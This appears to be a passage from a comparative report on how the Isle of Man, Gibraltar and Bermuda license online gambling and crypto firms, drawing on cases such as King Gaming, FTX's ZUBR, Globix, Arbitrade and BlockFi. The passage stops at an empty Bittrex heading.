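UNODC has discussed the Isle of Man in several reports. According to Manx News, it said in a 2024 report that criminals were exploiting "relaxed regulations" and the relative ease of getting a licence. Manx News also applies a phrase about laundering "billions in criminal proceeds" to the island. In UNODC (2024), the office's summary of its October 2024 report, that phrase describes poorly regulated gambling platforms and crypto firms in general, so it is not an estimate for the Isle of Man.

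The Commission rejected the October report. Vixio's *Isle Of Man Dismisses UN Report On Online Licensee Crime Links* (2024) reports that Jim Hughes, the Commission's director of operations, was "disappointed" by the allusion to lax controls. He pointed out that MONEYVAL's evaluators had given the Commission a very high technical mark in 2016. He also cited its entry controls, its continuing supervision and the inspection and enforcement division it set up in 2023.

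The 2016 rating is weak evidence because the evaluators gave it before King Gaming applied for a licence, and a technical rating covers only the written rules. The new division is better evidence, though it was set up six years after King Gaming got its licence.

In May 2025, seven months after Hughes's reply, the government conceded much of the point, acknowledging that criminals had infiltrated the island by getting past its controls. That does not establish whether licences were easy to get, which the numbers of refused and withdrawn applications would help to show. The island may just have been unlucky enough to be chosen by a capable group. Masood Karimipour, UNODC's representative for Southeast Asia, told the BBC that the Isle of Man operation was the first scam operation of its kind his office had seen in a Western country, which suggests either that the island was unusually open or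 that other Western countries have not yet noticed similar operations.

UNODC published another report in April 2025, which mentions the island 16 times. According to Isle of Man Today, it refers to a raided gaming company with links to a "criminally implicated" business group in Cambodia, and to a network of illegal gambling sites that displayed authorisations from regulators including the Isle of Man's. This time the Commission changed its tone and said that it took such information very seriously. It announced the report under the optimistic title *Isle of Man Continues to target transnational criminal actors, UNODC reports* (2025).

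In October 2026 the regulator warned consumers about gaming websites that falsely claimed to hold a Manx licence (Darbyshire, 2026, *Warning over gaming websites falsely claiming to be licensed*). A site that displays a Manx authorisation may therefore hold its own licence, operate under another company's through a white-label arrangement, or have made up the claim.

### The correction and its cost

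In March 2025 the government announced extra scrutiny of new gambling applications and a review of how the Commission licenses and supervises firms, according to Vixio's *Stung Isle Of Man Overhauling Asia Gambling Risk* (2025). A new legal order that year let the Commission share more information with police and foreign regulators. The Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *2025 Achievements & Key Aims for 2026* reports that officials also tightened visa processing and continued to review old applications, and that the government increased funding for a police team that works only on international money laundering.

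The sharpest change was the government's risk statement of May 2025, which declares a "limited appetite" for gambling firms with owners or controllers from East or Southeast Asia. Regulators will refuse new licences and review existing ones where several risk factors are present, including opaque company structures, owners whose wealth came from the region, and operators with little experience of online gambling.

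Judging firms by the region their owners come from is crude. It puts extra suspicion on an honest owner from Singapore and may miss a criminal from the region who has a bought passport and a European nominee. Checking where an owner's wealth came from helps, but the regulator must still know who the owner is, which was the difficulty with King Gaming. One argument for the statement is that a regulator that cannot verify facts in a region has good reason to take less business from there until it can.

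The best-known complaint came from Lyle Wraxall, who runs the government agency for growing the digital economy. He reportedly called the statement a "huge misstep" at an industry conference. His agency is also leading work on a new strategy for online gambling, which the statement is supposed to inform. The agency was therefore recruiting gambling firms while another part of the government was telling many of them not to come.

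Since the raid on King Gaming, 55 companies have surrendered or lost their online gambling licences. Bloomberg calculated that this rate was more than 150% above the average of the previous four years. The Commission's statements list only three cancellations, so nearly all the rest must have been surrenders. Some firms surrendered under pressure, as Boldwood did, but others, like PokerStars, had commercial reasons, so not all 55 were bad firms that the island expelled.

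The Commission issued only one new licence in the first half of 2026, according to Gaming Intelligence's *Isle of Man eGaming* (2026). Manx News reports that the Commission faced a funding gap of £778,000 for 2025–26 because licence numbers had fallen. In 2011–12, it collected more than three times what it spent. A regulator that depends on licence fees loses income when it gets stricter, just when it needs more inspectors, so the island would do better to fund the Commission from general taxation while the sector shrinks.

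The government's February 2026 assessment raised its rating of the gambling sector's money-laundering risk to medium-high and listed criminal ownership through front companies as one of the core threats. It covers both firms that take bets and firms that supply other gambling businesses. The Isle of Man GSC told operators to consider the findings by 1 September, four weeks before MONEYVAL's evaluators arrived.

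Manx police had several international money-laundering investigations open during the evaluators' visit. Darbyshire reports that experts in regulation do not necessarily see this as a bad sign, because it shows that the system detects crime. The government makes the same argument in its risk statement. The argument has some merit, since a place with no cases may not be looking for them, but it could be used to present any number of scandals as good news. Better evidence would be who found each case, how long the firm had held a licence by then, and whether anyone went to prison. The island has little evidence of prison sentences from the King Gaming case to show the evaluators.

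The September election brought in a new chief minister, Chris Thomas, who discussed beneficial ownership and police cooperation with British ministers in London in November (Morton (2026), *Chief Minister meets UK Ministers over financial crime*). The Commission has told licensees to expect changes to the rules on fit-and-proper checks, civil penalties and the surrender of licences from 16 December 2026 (Tupikova (2026), *Isle of Man GSC Details Fit and Proper and Penalty Changes*).

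## Gibraltar: a small set of gambling firms and the 2018 crypto rules

Gibraltar has about 30 gambling operators, while the Isle of Man had 84 licences in force in 2025 and 302 companies held Maltese ones. Gibraltar's gambling sector employs more than 3,400 people, or over 100 per operator, according to the Government of Gibraltar's *Ministerial Statement to Parliament on the Impact of the UK Autumn Budget* (2025). The same rough calculation gives about 50 per licensed company in Malta and 12 per licence on the Isle of Man. The three governments count jobs and licences differently, but that probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

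### Moving for tax

In the 1990s British gamblers paid a charge of about 9% on their bets, mostly to cover betting duty. In 1999 the bookmaker Victor Chandler moved his telephone business to Gibraltar, where the duty did not apply, and charged customers 3%. Larger rivals opened offshore services too. The British government responded in 2001 by replacing the duty with a tax on bookmakers' gross profits.

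The online casino operator 888 and the online poker company PartyGaming set up in Gibraltar next, and William Hill and Ladbrokes moved their online betting there in 2009. Gibraltar taxed gambling at 1%, capped at £425,000 a year for each operator, so for a large company the tax was more like a fixed fee.

Gibraltar's Gambling Act 2005 gave the industry a modern licensing law. The licensing authority's policy was to consider only companies with a record in gambling, sound finances and a realistic business plan. A start-up with no record could apply in Malta instead. This policy let Gibraltar rely on checks that others had already made. A listed bookmaker that has run British betting shops for decades has published accounts and known shareholders, so a licensing officer is much less likely to be misled by a trust and a second passport, as may have happened with King Gaming on the Isle of Man.

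The drawback is that Gibraltar depends on a few firms. According to government figures, gambling accounts for about 30% of GDP and a third of tax receipts, so an average licensee accounts for about 1% of GDP. The largest must account for several times that. If incentives alone decided how strict a regulator was, Gibraltar's would be the most lenient of the three.

### PartyGaming and the American market

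PartyGaming listed its shares in London in 2005, when it earned nearly 90% of its revenue from Americans. Like Neteller, it warned investors about American law. When the United States restricted payments to gambling sites in October 2006, PartyGaming stopped taking American players, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. PokerStars kept taking them and took over much of the business.

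Anurag Dikshit, one of PartyGaming's founders, pleaded guilty in December 2008 to an online gambling offence and agreed to forfeit $300 million. In April 2009 the company reached a non-prosecution agreement with prosecutors in Manhattan. It admitted it had taken bets from Americans in breach of American law and agreed to pay $105 million.

Players did not lose their balances. The losses fell on shareholders, who had read the warnings, and on a founder who had become extremely rich from the business. PartyGaming belongs with the solvent licensees that operated lawfully at home but broke the law in their customers' country. Gibraltar's preference for established companies did not prevent this, since PartyGaming was about as established as an online poker company could be.

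### What Britain changed in 2014

Britain's point-of-consumption law, in force from 1 November 2014, required Gibraltar's operators to get a second licence from the British regulator. A month later, operators began to owe British duty on what they kept from British players, wherever the operators were based. A Gibraltar operator keeping £100 million a year from British online casino players owed Britain nothing on that sum before December 2014 and £15 million afterwards. The duty on the same sum rose to £21 million in 2019 and £40 million in April 2026.

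The Gibraltar Betting and Gaming Association, the operators' trade body, challenged both measures in court and lost. Its case against the tax reached the EU Court of Justice, which decided in 2017 that Gibraltar and the United Kingdom counted as a single member state for this purpose, so the freedom to provide services between member states did not apply. Malta can invoke that freedom because it is a separate member state.

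The companies mostly stayed anyway. They had staff and managers in place, and Gibraltar still taxed company profits lightly. But in his *Speaking Note for the Gambling Bill* (2026), Nigel Feetham, the minister responsible for gambling, told parliament that Brexit eventually drove the EU-facing business out of Gibraltar. He said that more than 75% of the remaining sector, measured by what operators keep after paying out winnings, serves the United Kingdom.

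Most of the gambling that Gibraltar licenses now also comes under a larger regulator in the country where the players live, so Gibraltar's record after 2014 is hard to credit to Gibraltar alone. A company that wanted to avoid British supervision would have had little reason to choose a base that depends on British customers.

### British fines on Gibraltar's licensees

Britain's Gambling Commission has found serious failures at several of these companies. In 2017 it imposed a then-record £7.8 million penalty package on 888. More than 7,000 people had asked 888 to bar them because they feared they were gambling too much, but a technical fault let them play on its bingo site, where they deposited £3.5 million over 13 months. In 2022 the Commission fined 888 another £9.4 million. The company had let customers deposit £40,000 before checking where the money came from, and had given a health service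 worker who earned £1,400 a month a deposit limit of £1,300.

The group that owns Ladbrokes and Coral, whose online arm is in Gibraltar, paid more, £17 million in 2022, and William Hill's businesses paid £19.2 million in 2023. These were famous, solvent companies that honoured winning bets, so a licensing policy based on reputation and financial strength would approve them. They were still risky because they endangered customers who could not stop gambling, and a regulator could not detect that harm from a strong balance sheet.

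Gibraltar's regulator had licensed and supervised the same companies. Feetham concedes that the 2005 Act had a "practical weakness", because the regulator could respond to a breach of its terms only with the "nuclear option" of suspending or revoking a licence. Revoking 888's licence over a fault on a bingo site would have put a large employer out of business and left its customers to find another site. The regulator had separate powers over money laundering under the Proceeds of Crime Act.

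### Why the FATF greylisted Gibraltar

The FATF put Gibraltar on its greylist in June 2022 and removed it in February 2024. The action plan mainly required supervisors of businesses other than banks to impose money-laundering penalties that would deter people, and the authorities to confiscate more criminal money through the courts.

The FATF's first demand covered gambling. The FATF counts casinos as non-financial businesses, and its president at the time named gaming operators and lawyers as businesses Gibraltar needed to focus on. But its stated complaint was weak punishment, and it did not accuse Gibraltar of licensing criminals.

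Crypto was not a stated reason for the listing. The evaluation behind it dates from 2019, and Vasquez (2019), who co-founded a licensed crypto firm in Gibraltar, wrote soon after the evaluators' visit that they had left crypto out because EU money-laundering rules did not yet cover it. The listing is therefore not evidence for or against the crypto regime. Gibraltar's own 2025 risk assessment does list virtual assets, company management and cross-border finance as high-risk services (Government of Gibraltar, 2025).

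The European Commission kept Gibraltar on its separate high-risk list until 2025, more than a year after the FATF had finished.

### The Gambling Act 2025

The new Act grew out of a 2016 review, and Feetham attributes the delay to Brexit, the FATF process, the pandemic and the campaign against British tax rises. Parliament passed it in March 2026, despite the year in its name. All but 23 of its sections took effect on 1 April, according to the Government of Gibraltar's *Notice of Commencement* (2026).

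The Gambling Act 2025 gives the regulator a graded set of penalties and sets up a tribunal to hear appeals. Licensees must have a substantial presence in Gibraltar, which they can show through offices, employees and local tax. Focus Gaming News' *Gibraltar Gambling Act 2025 enters force* describes the aim as ending "brass plate" operations, companies with little more than a name on a door. According to Feetham, the old law relied too heavily on where a company kept its servers, and cloud computing has made that a poor guide to where the business is run.

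The Act also covers more of the companies that supply gambling operators, including marketing firms, which had until 1 October 2026 to get a licence. This is sensible because an advertiser who pursues problem gamblers can do as much damage as the casino. Existing operators did not have to apply again. According to the law firm Hassans, the authorities treat an old licence as a new one until they issue a replacement, so the stricter presence test may take a while to affect anyone.

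In a late amendment, however, the government took free draws for prizes such as houses and cars out of the Act's scope, in line with British law. Feetham told parliament that this would let prize-draw companies consider moving to Gibraltar.

### Nine principles for crypto

Gibraltar's crypto rules took effect on 1 January 2018, ten months before Malta's. They apply to any business operating in or from Gibraltar that uses distributed ledger technology (shared transaction records such as a blockchain) to store or transmit value belonging to other people. An exchange that holds customers' bitcoin therefore needs a licence from the Gibraltar Financial Services Commission (GFSC), while a fund that buys bitcoin on its own account generally does not.

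Gibraltar set nine principles for crypto firms, whereas Malta used a test to classify tokens and divided firms into four classes with fixed minimum capital. A Gibraltar licensee must act honestly, look after customers' interests, keep adequate resources, manage its risks, protect customers' assets, govern itself properly, keep its systems secure, guard against financial crime, and be able to close in an orderly and solvent way. The government later added a tenth principle, on market integrity.

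The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission defends this method in *Scope of the DLT Framework*, arguing that rigid rules soon go out of date in a fast-moving industry. Under Malta's 2018 law, an exchange holding £200 million of customers' tokens could meet the capital requirement with €730,000. In Gibraltar, the regulator could decide that "adequate" capital meant £10 million, because one theft could cost that much. It could also accept much less, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which it had done.

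Supporters of the regime call it "right touch, not light touch". The slogan appears in Advoc's *Isolas help Huobi Group obtain their DLT licence*, which promotes the work of ISOLAS, the law firm that has advised on most of Gibraltar's crypto licences. Albert Isola, the minister who led the regime's creation, had been a partner at ISOLAS before he entered politics and had also advised the regulator. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a population of 40,000. They mean that few local experts could judge the regime independently, but they aren't evidence of favouritism.

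Licensing was slow, which suggests real scrutiny. Quedex, a derivatives exchange, waited 15 months for its licence, according to the Government of Gibraltar's *Quedex Awarded DLT Licence by Gibraltar Financial Services Commission* (2019). Gibraltar had five licensees by January 2019, a year into the regime, and Vasquez counted about ten by the middle of that year. The regulator now takes applications in three compulsory stages, beginning with the business model, capital and key people. Chambers and Partners' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) adds that the regulator may offer an optional fourth stage, in which the firm tests its systems in a controlled setting.

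Some crypto firms, such as those that issue their own tokens, have only had to register for money-laundering supervision instead of getting a full licence, much as on the Isle of Man. In 2026 the regulator has been moving registered firms to full licensing.

### The licensees of 2020

Gibraltar had 13 licensed crypto firms in September 2020. The Government of Gibraltar's *Gibraltar Regulator Refreshes Jurisdiction’s Distributed Ledger Technology Regulation* (2020) named six of them as examples of the kind of company Gibraltar attracted.

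| Licensee | Business | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| eToro | Trading app for shares and crypto | Listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York in 2025 |
| Huobi | Large exchange founded in China | Changed owners in 2022 and became HTX in 2023 |
| Xapo | Bitcoin storage | Became a licensed bank in Gibraltar |
| LMAX Digital | Exchange for institutions | Stayed in business |
| Bitso | Mexican exchange | Grew into one of Latin America's largest |
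| Gnosis | Blockchain software | Continued as a project steered by holders of its token |

The other names come from separate announcements. Coinfloor, Covesting and the Gibraltar Blockchain Exchange got licences in the first year. CEX.IO, Lendingblock, Quedex and Vasquez's own firm, Digital Asset Management, followed in 2019, and Currency.com got its licence in July 2020. With the six in the table, that makes 14, one more than the government counted, so at least one firm had probably left by September 2020.

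None of the 14 is known to have collapsed owing money to its customers. This is a good record for companies that went through 2022, when a crash in crypto prices caused several large exchanges and lenders to fail. The evidence is stronger for the six well-known firms than for the smaller ones, which can close without much notice. Vasquez reported in 2019 that some firms had scaled back in Gibraltar and that some crypto projects there had gone into liquidation, though he does not say that those projects held licences.

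Some surviving firms also have less use for a Gibraltar licence, because it gives no right to serve customers in the EU, whereas an authorisation under MiCA covers 30 countries. Counting the firms that still hold a licence would therefore not separate those that failed from those that found a better licence, as with PokerStars and its Manx licence.

A licence can cover only a small part of a firm's business, as Huobi's did. Its Gibraltar company got a licence in 2018, but the group did not announce until late 2021 that it would move its main exchange for ordinary crypto trading to Gibraltar. For those three years, a customer who saw that Huobi had a Gibraltar licence might have wrongly assumed that it protected an account at the main exchange. In 2023 Malaysia's securities regulator ordered Huobi to stop serving Malaysians because it had not registered there. Huobi was therefore a licensee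 that operated illegally in a customer's country, whether or not it followed the rules in Gibraltar.

The regulator has also revoked licences. It revoked Quickbit's after an inspection in February 2023 found failures in the company's customer checks, according to Finance Magnates' *Gibraltar Authority Revokes Quickbit’s License over Proceeds of Crime Act Violations*. Quickbit had already stopped operating in Gibraltar early that year, so the revocation served more to warn other firms than to protect Quickbit's customers.

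### FTX's subsidiary and Bullish

Gibraltar had a closer link to FTX, the worst crypto failure of 2022, than its record suggests. ZUBR, a small derivatives exchange, received approval in principle from Gibraltar's regulator in March 2020. FTX, then one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, bought ZUBR in 2021, and the regulator granted the full licence that September, as CoinDesk's *FTX-Owned Derivatives Exchange ZUBR Approved in Gibraltar as a DLT Provider* (2021) reported. FTX presented the licence as a key step towards a "trustworthy and compliant exchange group".

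FTX collapsed 14 months later with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and an American jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Register of Digital Asset Businesses* (2022) still listed the Gibraltar licence among the group's credentials when the Bahamas suspended the licence of FTX's Bahamian subsidiary.

A fit-and-proper check should cover a licensee's owner, so the GFSC had presumably checked FTX and found it acceptable. Nearly everyone else had accepted it too, including some of the world's best-known investors. FTX chose the Bahamas for its headquarters in the same month it got the Gibraltar licence. If it had chosen Gibraltar instead, an unremarkable licensing decision would have become the territory's biggest scandal.

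Bullish, another exchange, got its licence at about the time Huobi announced its move. Its sponsor, Block.one, had paid $24 million in 2019 to settle an American case over an unregistered token sale worth billions. Bullish has still done well. It listed on the New York Stock Exchange in August 2025, and in June 2026 the GFSC allowed it to offer trading in tokenised securities (shares and similar assets recorded on a blockchain) to investors outside the United States. Its lawyers announced the approval in *Bullish authorised to offer trading in tokenised securities* (Garcia and Curtis, 2026).

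Gibraltar's licensed and registered crypto firms hold more than £3.75 billion for clients, according to Sovereign Group's *Gibraltar’s Strengthening Confidence as a Dynamic International Financial Centre*. That is roughly £94,000 per resident, so the government could not realistically compensate customers if a large licensee lost their assets. Customers therefore depend on firms following the principle on protecting customers' assets.

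### Globix

Gibraltar's best-known crypto failure, the platform Globix, never had a licence. It operated from Gibraltar through Miracle World Ventures, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. Globix promised investors 1% a day from automated trading, according to Grant Thornton, the accountants who traced its assets. At that rate, £1,000 would compound to nearly £38,000 in a year.

Globix investors lost access to their money in 2022. The Olive Press' *Ex-leaders, King's Counsels and leaders of the opposition* (2023), which covers the court hearings, dates the lock-out to early in the year. *Globix Liquidators Compel Crypto Exchanges to Reveal Customer Information* (Thomas, 2023) dates the platform's closure to June. Damian Carreras, its sole shareholder and director, put the company into voluntary liquidation on 10 March 2023, a week after the Olive Press broke the story. Grant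 Thornton estimated the shortfall at $43 million.

The liquidators obtained the Gibraltar courts' first order freezing crypto assets, which required Binance to block transfers from certain wallets. According to Begbies Traynor (2023), they also found that about $28 million had gone from a wallet in Carreras's name to one belonging to the partner of his associate Pavel Sidorov. Of that, $10 million went on to Garantex, a Russian exchange that the United States had sanctioned.

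Carreras and Sidorov deny that Globix was a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, and told the court it was a legitimate trading platform. According to Thomas, Carreras blames a theft. He said that a Ukrainian company had stolen the platform's records and that kidnappers had deleted messages from Sidorov's phone, according to the liquidators' lawyers in Hassans' *Globix*.

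The GFSC issued a consumer alert that Miracle World Ventures was not authorised to offer regulated services in Gibraltar, according to *Gibraltar politician and other big shots among the investors* (Finch, 2023). A source quoted there calls Globix an "unlicensed investment vehicle", and it is not among the firms that the government or the licensees announced. The nine principles therefore did not protect its customers, and its failure is not evidence of how well the GFSC screened applicants.

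The Globix case raises doubts about how well the GFSC watched for unlicensed firms. Globix took and held other people's crypto, apparently from within Gibraltar, an activity the 2018 rules cover. The regulator can order firms to stop and ask the Supreme Court for an injunction. But its alert came only around the time of the liquidation, at least nine months after investors lost access to their funds. The investors included at least one sitting member of parliament and several leading lawyers. With clients like these in such a small place, somebody close to the regulator had probably heard of a scheme paying 30% a month.

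Most of the losses from licensed firms in this record fell on people abroad. Globix is an exception, as many of its investors lived in Gibraltar. A senior legal source told the newspaper that some of them help draft the territory's crypto rules and would rather write off the money than admit they were fooled.

Other firms have used Gibraltar's name without holding a licence there. CoinGeek's *Gibraltar regulator warns against 4 digital currency trading platforms* reports that the GFSC warned of four trading sites that falsely claimed to hold its licence. A company associated with Atari Casino, which accepted crypto, registered in Gibraltar, and press reports were misleading about its licensing. The Government of Gibraltar's *Atari Casino* notice explains that the casino had neither applied for nor received a gambling licence. The gambling regulator would probably have objected to the company's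 registration if it had been told, so a check at the company registry could have caught the problem earlier.

### Selection or luck

Gibraltar's 14 crypto licensees, none of which is known to have collapsed, are a small sample. In the invented example at the start of this account, 6.5% of licensees were bad under a regulator with good screening, and 17% were bad under one with weak screening and the same applicants. If each licensee is an independent draw, the good regulator would have no bad firms among 14 about 39% of the time, and the weak one about 7% of the time. So the record counts against Gibraltar having licensed carelessly, but it cannot show that the screening was excellent.

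The mix of businesses also helps, because most of the 14 were exchanges or custodians, which can survive a price crash if they leave customers' assets alone. The exception was Lendingblock, a lending platform, and lenders depend on borrowers repaying.

Gibraltar's choice of firms explains more of its gambling record. It required applicants to have a track record and sound finances, which kept out the kind of newcomer that Malta and the Isle of Man let in. Since 2014 the British regulator has also supervised most of the business. Gibraltar has had no known equivalent of Betuniq or King Gaming. Its policy could not prevent the failures at 888 and William Hill, because they were the kind of established company it was designed to admit.

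Gibraltar could also be selective more easily while British customers brought in plenty of money. Its government estimated that the British duty increases could cost it up to £160 million (The Olive Press, 2025). Feetham told parliament in March 2026 that his ministry was working "intensively and at pace" to fill the gap. He had met potential investors at a gambling conference in Barcelona, expected one licence application shortly, and was working with others who had approached the government at a crypto conference in Hong Kong. By June, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle's *Gaming diversification attracting emerging sectors to Rock, Feetham says*, the prospects included prediction markets and companies dealing in stablecoins. These industries are younger than bookmaking, and fewer of their firms have the long history that Gibraltar used to ask for.

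Under the new Act, the minister is still the licensing authority unless he appoints someone else. ISOLAS's *Gambling Act Part 2 2025* (2025) notes that nobody may direct the authority's decisions on individual licences, although it must follow the government's general gambling policy. This means Feetham has been recruiting companies whose applications he or his appointee will decide.

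## Bermuda: the Digital Asset Business Act, BlockFi and Bittrex

Bermuda legalised casinos in 2014 but never became a licensing centre for online gambling, so this section covers only crypto. The island's main financial business is reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own largest losses. Only London and New York have bigger insurance markets, according to the law firm Carey Olsen's *Bermuda digital assets* (2025). One regulator, the Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA), supervises all of it.

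When crypto firms arrived, the BMA had long experience judging whether companies such as reinsurers could pay what they owed. But a reinsurer's customers are other insurance companies, which have lawyers and actuaries to read the contracts. One of the BMA's crypto licensees had hundreds of thousands of account holders, many with small balances, who probably had not read their contracts.

David Burt became premier in 2017 and wanted financial technology to diversify the economy. Parliament passed the Digital Asset Business Act within a year. It covers any Bermudian company that issues tokens, runs an exchange, holds customers' crypto, makes payments with it or lends it, wherever the customers live. It also covers foreign companies that do these things from Bermuda. Operating without a licence is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison.

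### Test, modified and full licences

The Act has three classes of licence, according to Carey Olsen's *A guide to blockchain and cryptocurrency laws and regulations 2026* (2025) and the Bermuda chapter of Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026).

| Class | Purpose | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (test) | Trying out a service on a small scale | 3 to 12 months, which the BMA can extend | Capped volume of business, and a duty to tell customers which class the firm holds |
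| M (modified) | Launching a service that works, before the firm can meet every rule | Usually 12 months | As for class T, with limits set case by case |
| F (full) | Any or all digital asset business | No end date | Whatever conditions the BMA chooses to add |

A test licence limits how much customer money a firm can lose. Suppose the BMA lets a new custodian take 200 customers with at most $1,000 each. If the firm turns out to be a fraud, customers lose no more than $200,000, and the BMA has learned something about the firm. The method depends on the firm respecting the cap and on the danger growing with the size of the licensed company.

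Before licensing a firm in any class, the BMA must be satisfied that it meets the Act's minimum criteria. The firm's controllers and officers must be fit and proper, and it must run its business prudently and with integrity and skill. Its governance must suit its size and risks. If the firm belongs to a group, its position in the group must not obstruct supervision. Anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a licensee must notify the BMA, which has three months to object.

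Each licensee also appoints a senior representative whom the BMA approves, normally with an office on the island. The representative has a personal duty to tell the BMA about certain events, including the firm's likely insolvency, a breach of its licence conditions, or criminal proceedings against it anywhere. A representative who depends on the firm for a salary may be slow to report it, but the BMA can hold that person responsible. Holders of modified and full licences must also keep a head office in Bermuda and manage the business from there.

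A firm that holds customers' assets must keep them separate from its own and hold enough of each token to cover what it owes. It must also have a trust account, a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay) or insurance for customers' benefit. A court later relied on these custody duties to decide a case involving about $63 million.

### Arbitrade, which never had a licence

Between May and September 2018, the people behind a crypto venture called Arbitrade set up five companies in Bermuda. They bought Victoria Hall, an office building in the capital, Hamilton, for $6.5 million and promised hundreds of jobs. Arbitrade announced that it had title to $10 billion in gold and would back each of its "Dignity" tokens with $1 worth of gold. The $10 billion was more than Bermuda's economy produced in a year, and at 2018 prices it would buy about 250 tonnes of gold, roughly three times what Australia's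 central bank held.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued in September 2022, alleging that the gold purchase was a sham intended to raise the token's price. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (2022), a Dubai trading company called SION was to hand over the gold in return for payment that included a stake in Arbitrade, 150 million Dignity tokens and a fee of about $1 million a month. The tokens traded at around 11 to 16 cents, so SION was supposedly giving up $10 billion of gold for tokens worth perhaps $20 million, a stake in a start-up and the monthly fee.

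The only proof of the gold was a one-page vault receipt for a "package" said to contain a certificate. Arbitrade hired two accounting firms but asked them only to confirm documents, and then announced that accountants had verified the gold. Its chief operations officer told a third firm that "counting bars I believe is overkill", and that firm refused the job when it learned that it would not be looking at any gold.

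According to the SEC (2022), two of the men behind the scheme sold at least $36.8 million of Dignity at inflated prices. One of them, Troy Hogg, owned 60% of Arbitrade and controlled it, though he was never an officer or director.

The American case has not produced a verdict. The four individual defendants deny the charges, according to The Royal Gazette's *Arbitrade crypto fraud trial postponed*. The court moved the trial from July to October 2025 after a rush of late filings. It then postponed the trial indefinitely because a government shutdown had sent most of the SEC's lawyers home, according to The Royal Gazette's *US Government shutdown delays crypto fraud trial*. In January 2026 one defendant was still contesting the Florida court's jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Arbitrade Ltd. et al*.

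Canadian authorities got further. In 2024 Ontario's Capital Markets Tribunal found that Hogg had defrauded investors and that the Bermudian company had traded without registration and distributed securities illegally (Capital Markets Tribunal (2024)). The tribunal ordered the respondents to give up US$51.7 million and pay C$4.5 million in penalties. An Ontario court later upheld the fraud finding and the sanctions, according to Investment Executive's *Court upholds tribunal’s findings in crypto case*.

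Arbitrade never held a licence under the Act, so the BMA had not vetted it as a crypto business. It did have permission to buy property, which foreign-owned companies need in Bermuda. Strangeways recounts in *Fintech special report* that Burt told parliament the company had gone through "enhanced due diligence" for that permission, and that he had asked officials for more background on its beneficial owner. An investor in Ontario could easily have taken that as approval of the whole business.

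David Marchant edits OffshoreAlert, a news site that investigates offshore finance. He told Strangeways that he had written to Burt and another minister offering worrying information about the people behind Arbitrade, and that neither asked to see it. His site had found the warning signs with only a few hours of database searches.

Arbitrade, like Binance in Malta, used a jurisdiction's name to promote itself without holding a licence there, though Binance had a real exchange. According to the Ontario findings, Arbitrade was defrauding people regardless of market conditions, so neither Bermuda's licensing nor the state of the crypto market explains what went wrong. The government was at fault for lending the company credibility before the regulator had examined it.

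The government seems to have accepted this. In a statement printed by TNN Bermuda, apparently from the government, Bermuda promised to "no longer entertain the bold pledges" of companies that did not yet have a licence. It also promised to help sell Victoria Hall for the victims' benefit if the courts take it from Arbitrade's principals. Arbitrade apparently never moved in, according to OffshoreAlert, and the city sued it for $168,101 in unpaid local taxes.

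A smaller company, Uulala, is better evidence about the BMA's screening. In October 2018 it became the first firm to get permission for a public token sale in Bermuda, after the BMA vetted it, and Burt recorded a video for its website. Marchant had warned about this company too. In August 2021 its American parent settled SEC charges of defrauding more than 1,000 investors in a token sale that raised over $9 million. The parent and the founders agreed to permanently disable the tokens, without admitting or denying the allegations.

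### BlockFi International

BlockFi was an American lender that borrowed crypto from its customers, paid them interest and lent it out at higher rates. On 21 January 2022 it incorporated a Bermudian company, BlockFi International, and obtained a full licence for it the same day. The licence let it serve customers outside the United States. Burt called this a testament to Bermuda's "regulatory clarity and flexibility".

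Within three weeks the SEC charged the parent with failing to register its interest accounts and misleading investors about the risk in its loans. BlockFi agreed to pay $100 million in penalties and stopped opening interest accounts for new American customers. The Bermudian company could still accept customers outside the United States. The licence therefore let BlockFi expand abroad just as the SEC was closing the American market to the same product, whether or not anyone at the BMA saw it that way.

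The BMA almost certainly knew about the dispute, since several American states had taken action against the interest accounts in the summer of 2021, six months before the licence. Bermudian law prevents the BMA from discussing individual firms, so it would not tell Strangeways whether it had missed any warning signs.

BlockFi, the parent company, lost $80 million in mid-2022 when the crypto hedge fund Three Arrows Capital defaulted. FTX then committed $250 million to rescue BlockFi, which tied BlockFi's survival to FTX. After FTX collapsed that November, BlockFi and eight affiliates filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey, and BlockFi International asked Bermuda's Supreme Court to appoint liquidators. BlockFi's lawyers told the bankruptcy court that it had $355 million stuck on FTX's exchange and had lent another $671 million to FTX's trading affiliate. BlockFi International had held its Bermuda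 licence for ten months. Licensees file a prudential return once a year, so it probably failed before its first was due.

BlockFi's Bermudian subsidiary was lawfully licensed and collapsed because of its parent's lending. The wider market triggered the collapse, but other crypto companies survived the same year because they had not lent a billion dollars to one group. The Bermudian licence did not cause the failure, but it did not protect customers either, because the BMA had approved a subsidiary whose safety depended on loans made in New Jersey.

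BlockFi customers' recoveries depended on which account they had. Those who kept crypto in a wallet still owned it, and in May 2023 an American judge ruled that about $300 million in wallets should go back to them. A month later Bermuda's chief justice held that digital assets count as property under the island's law. Chambers explains that BlockFi's contract kept wallet customers' assets out of its insolvent estate.

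Customers with interest accounts had lent BlockFi their crypto, so they had to wait for repayment as creditors. In July 2024 the administrator of the American bankruptcy, who had sold BlockFi's claims against FTX at a good price, announced that customers with eligible claims would be paid in full. At the time of the bankruptcy, commentators had thought interest account customers were unlikely to get their money back.

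"In full" meant the dollar value of customers' crypto on the day of the bankruptcy. Bitcoin was then worth about $16,000, and by July 2024 it was above $60,000. A customer who had lent BlockFi one bitcoin would get about $16,000, enough to buy back about a quarter of it. Customers waited twenty months and missed the recovery in prices, but they did not lose what their accounts were worth when BlockFi failed.

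### Bittrex Global (Bermuda)

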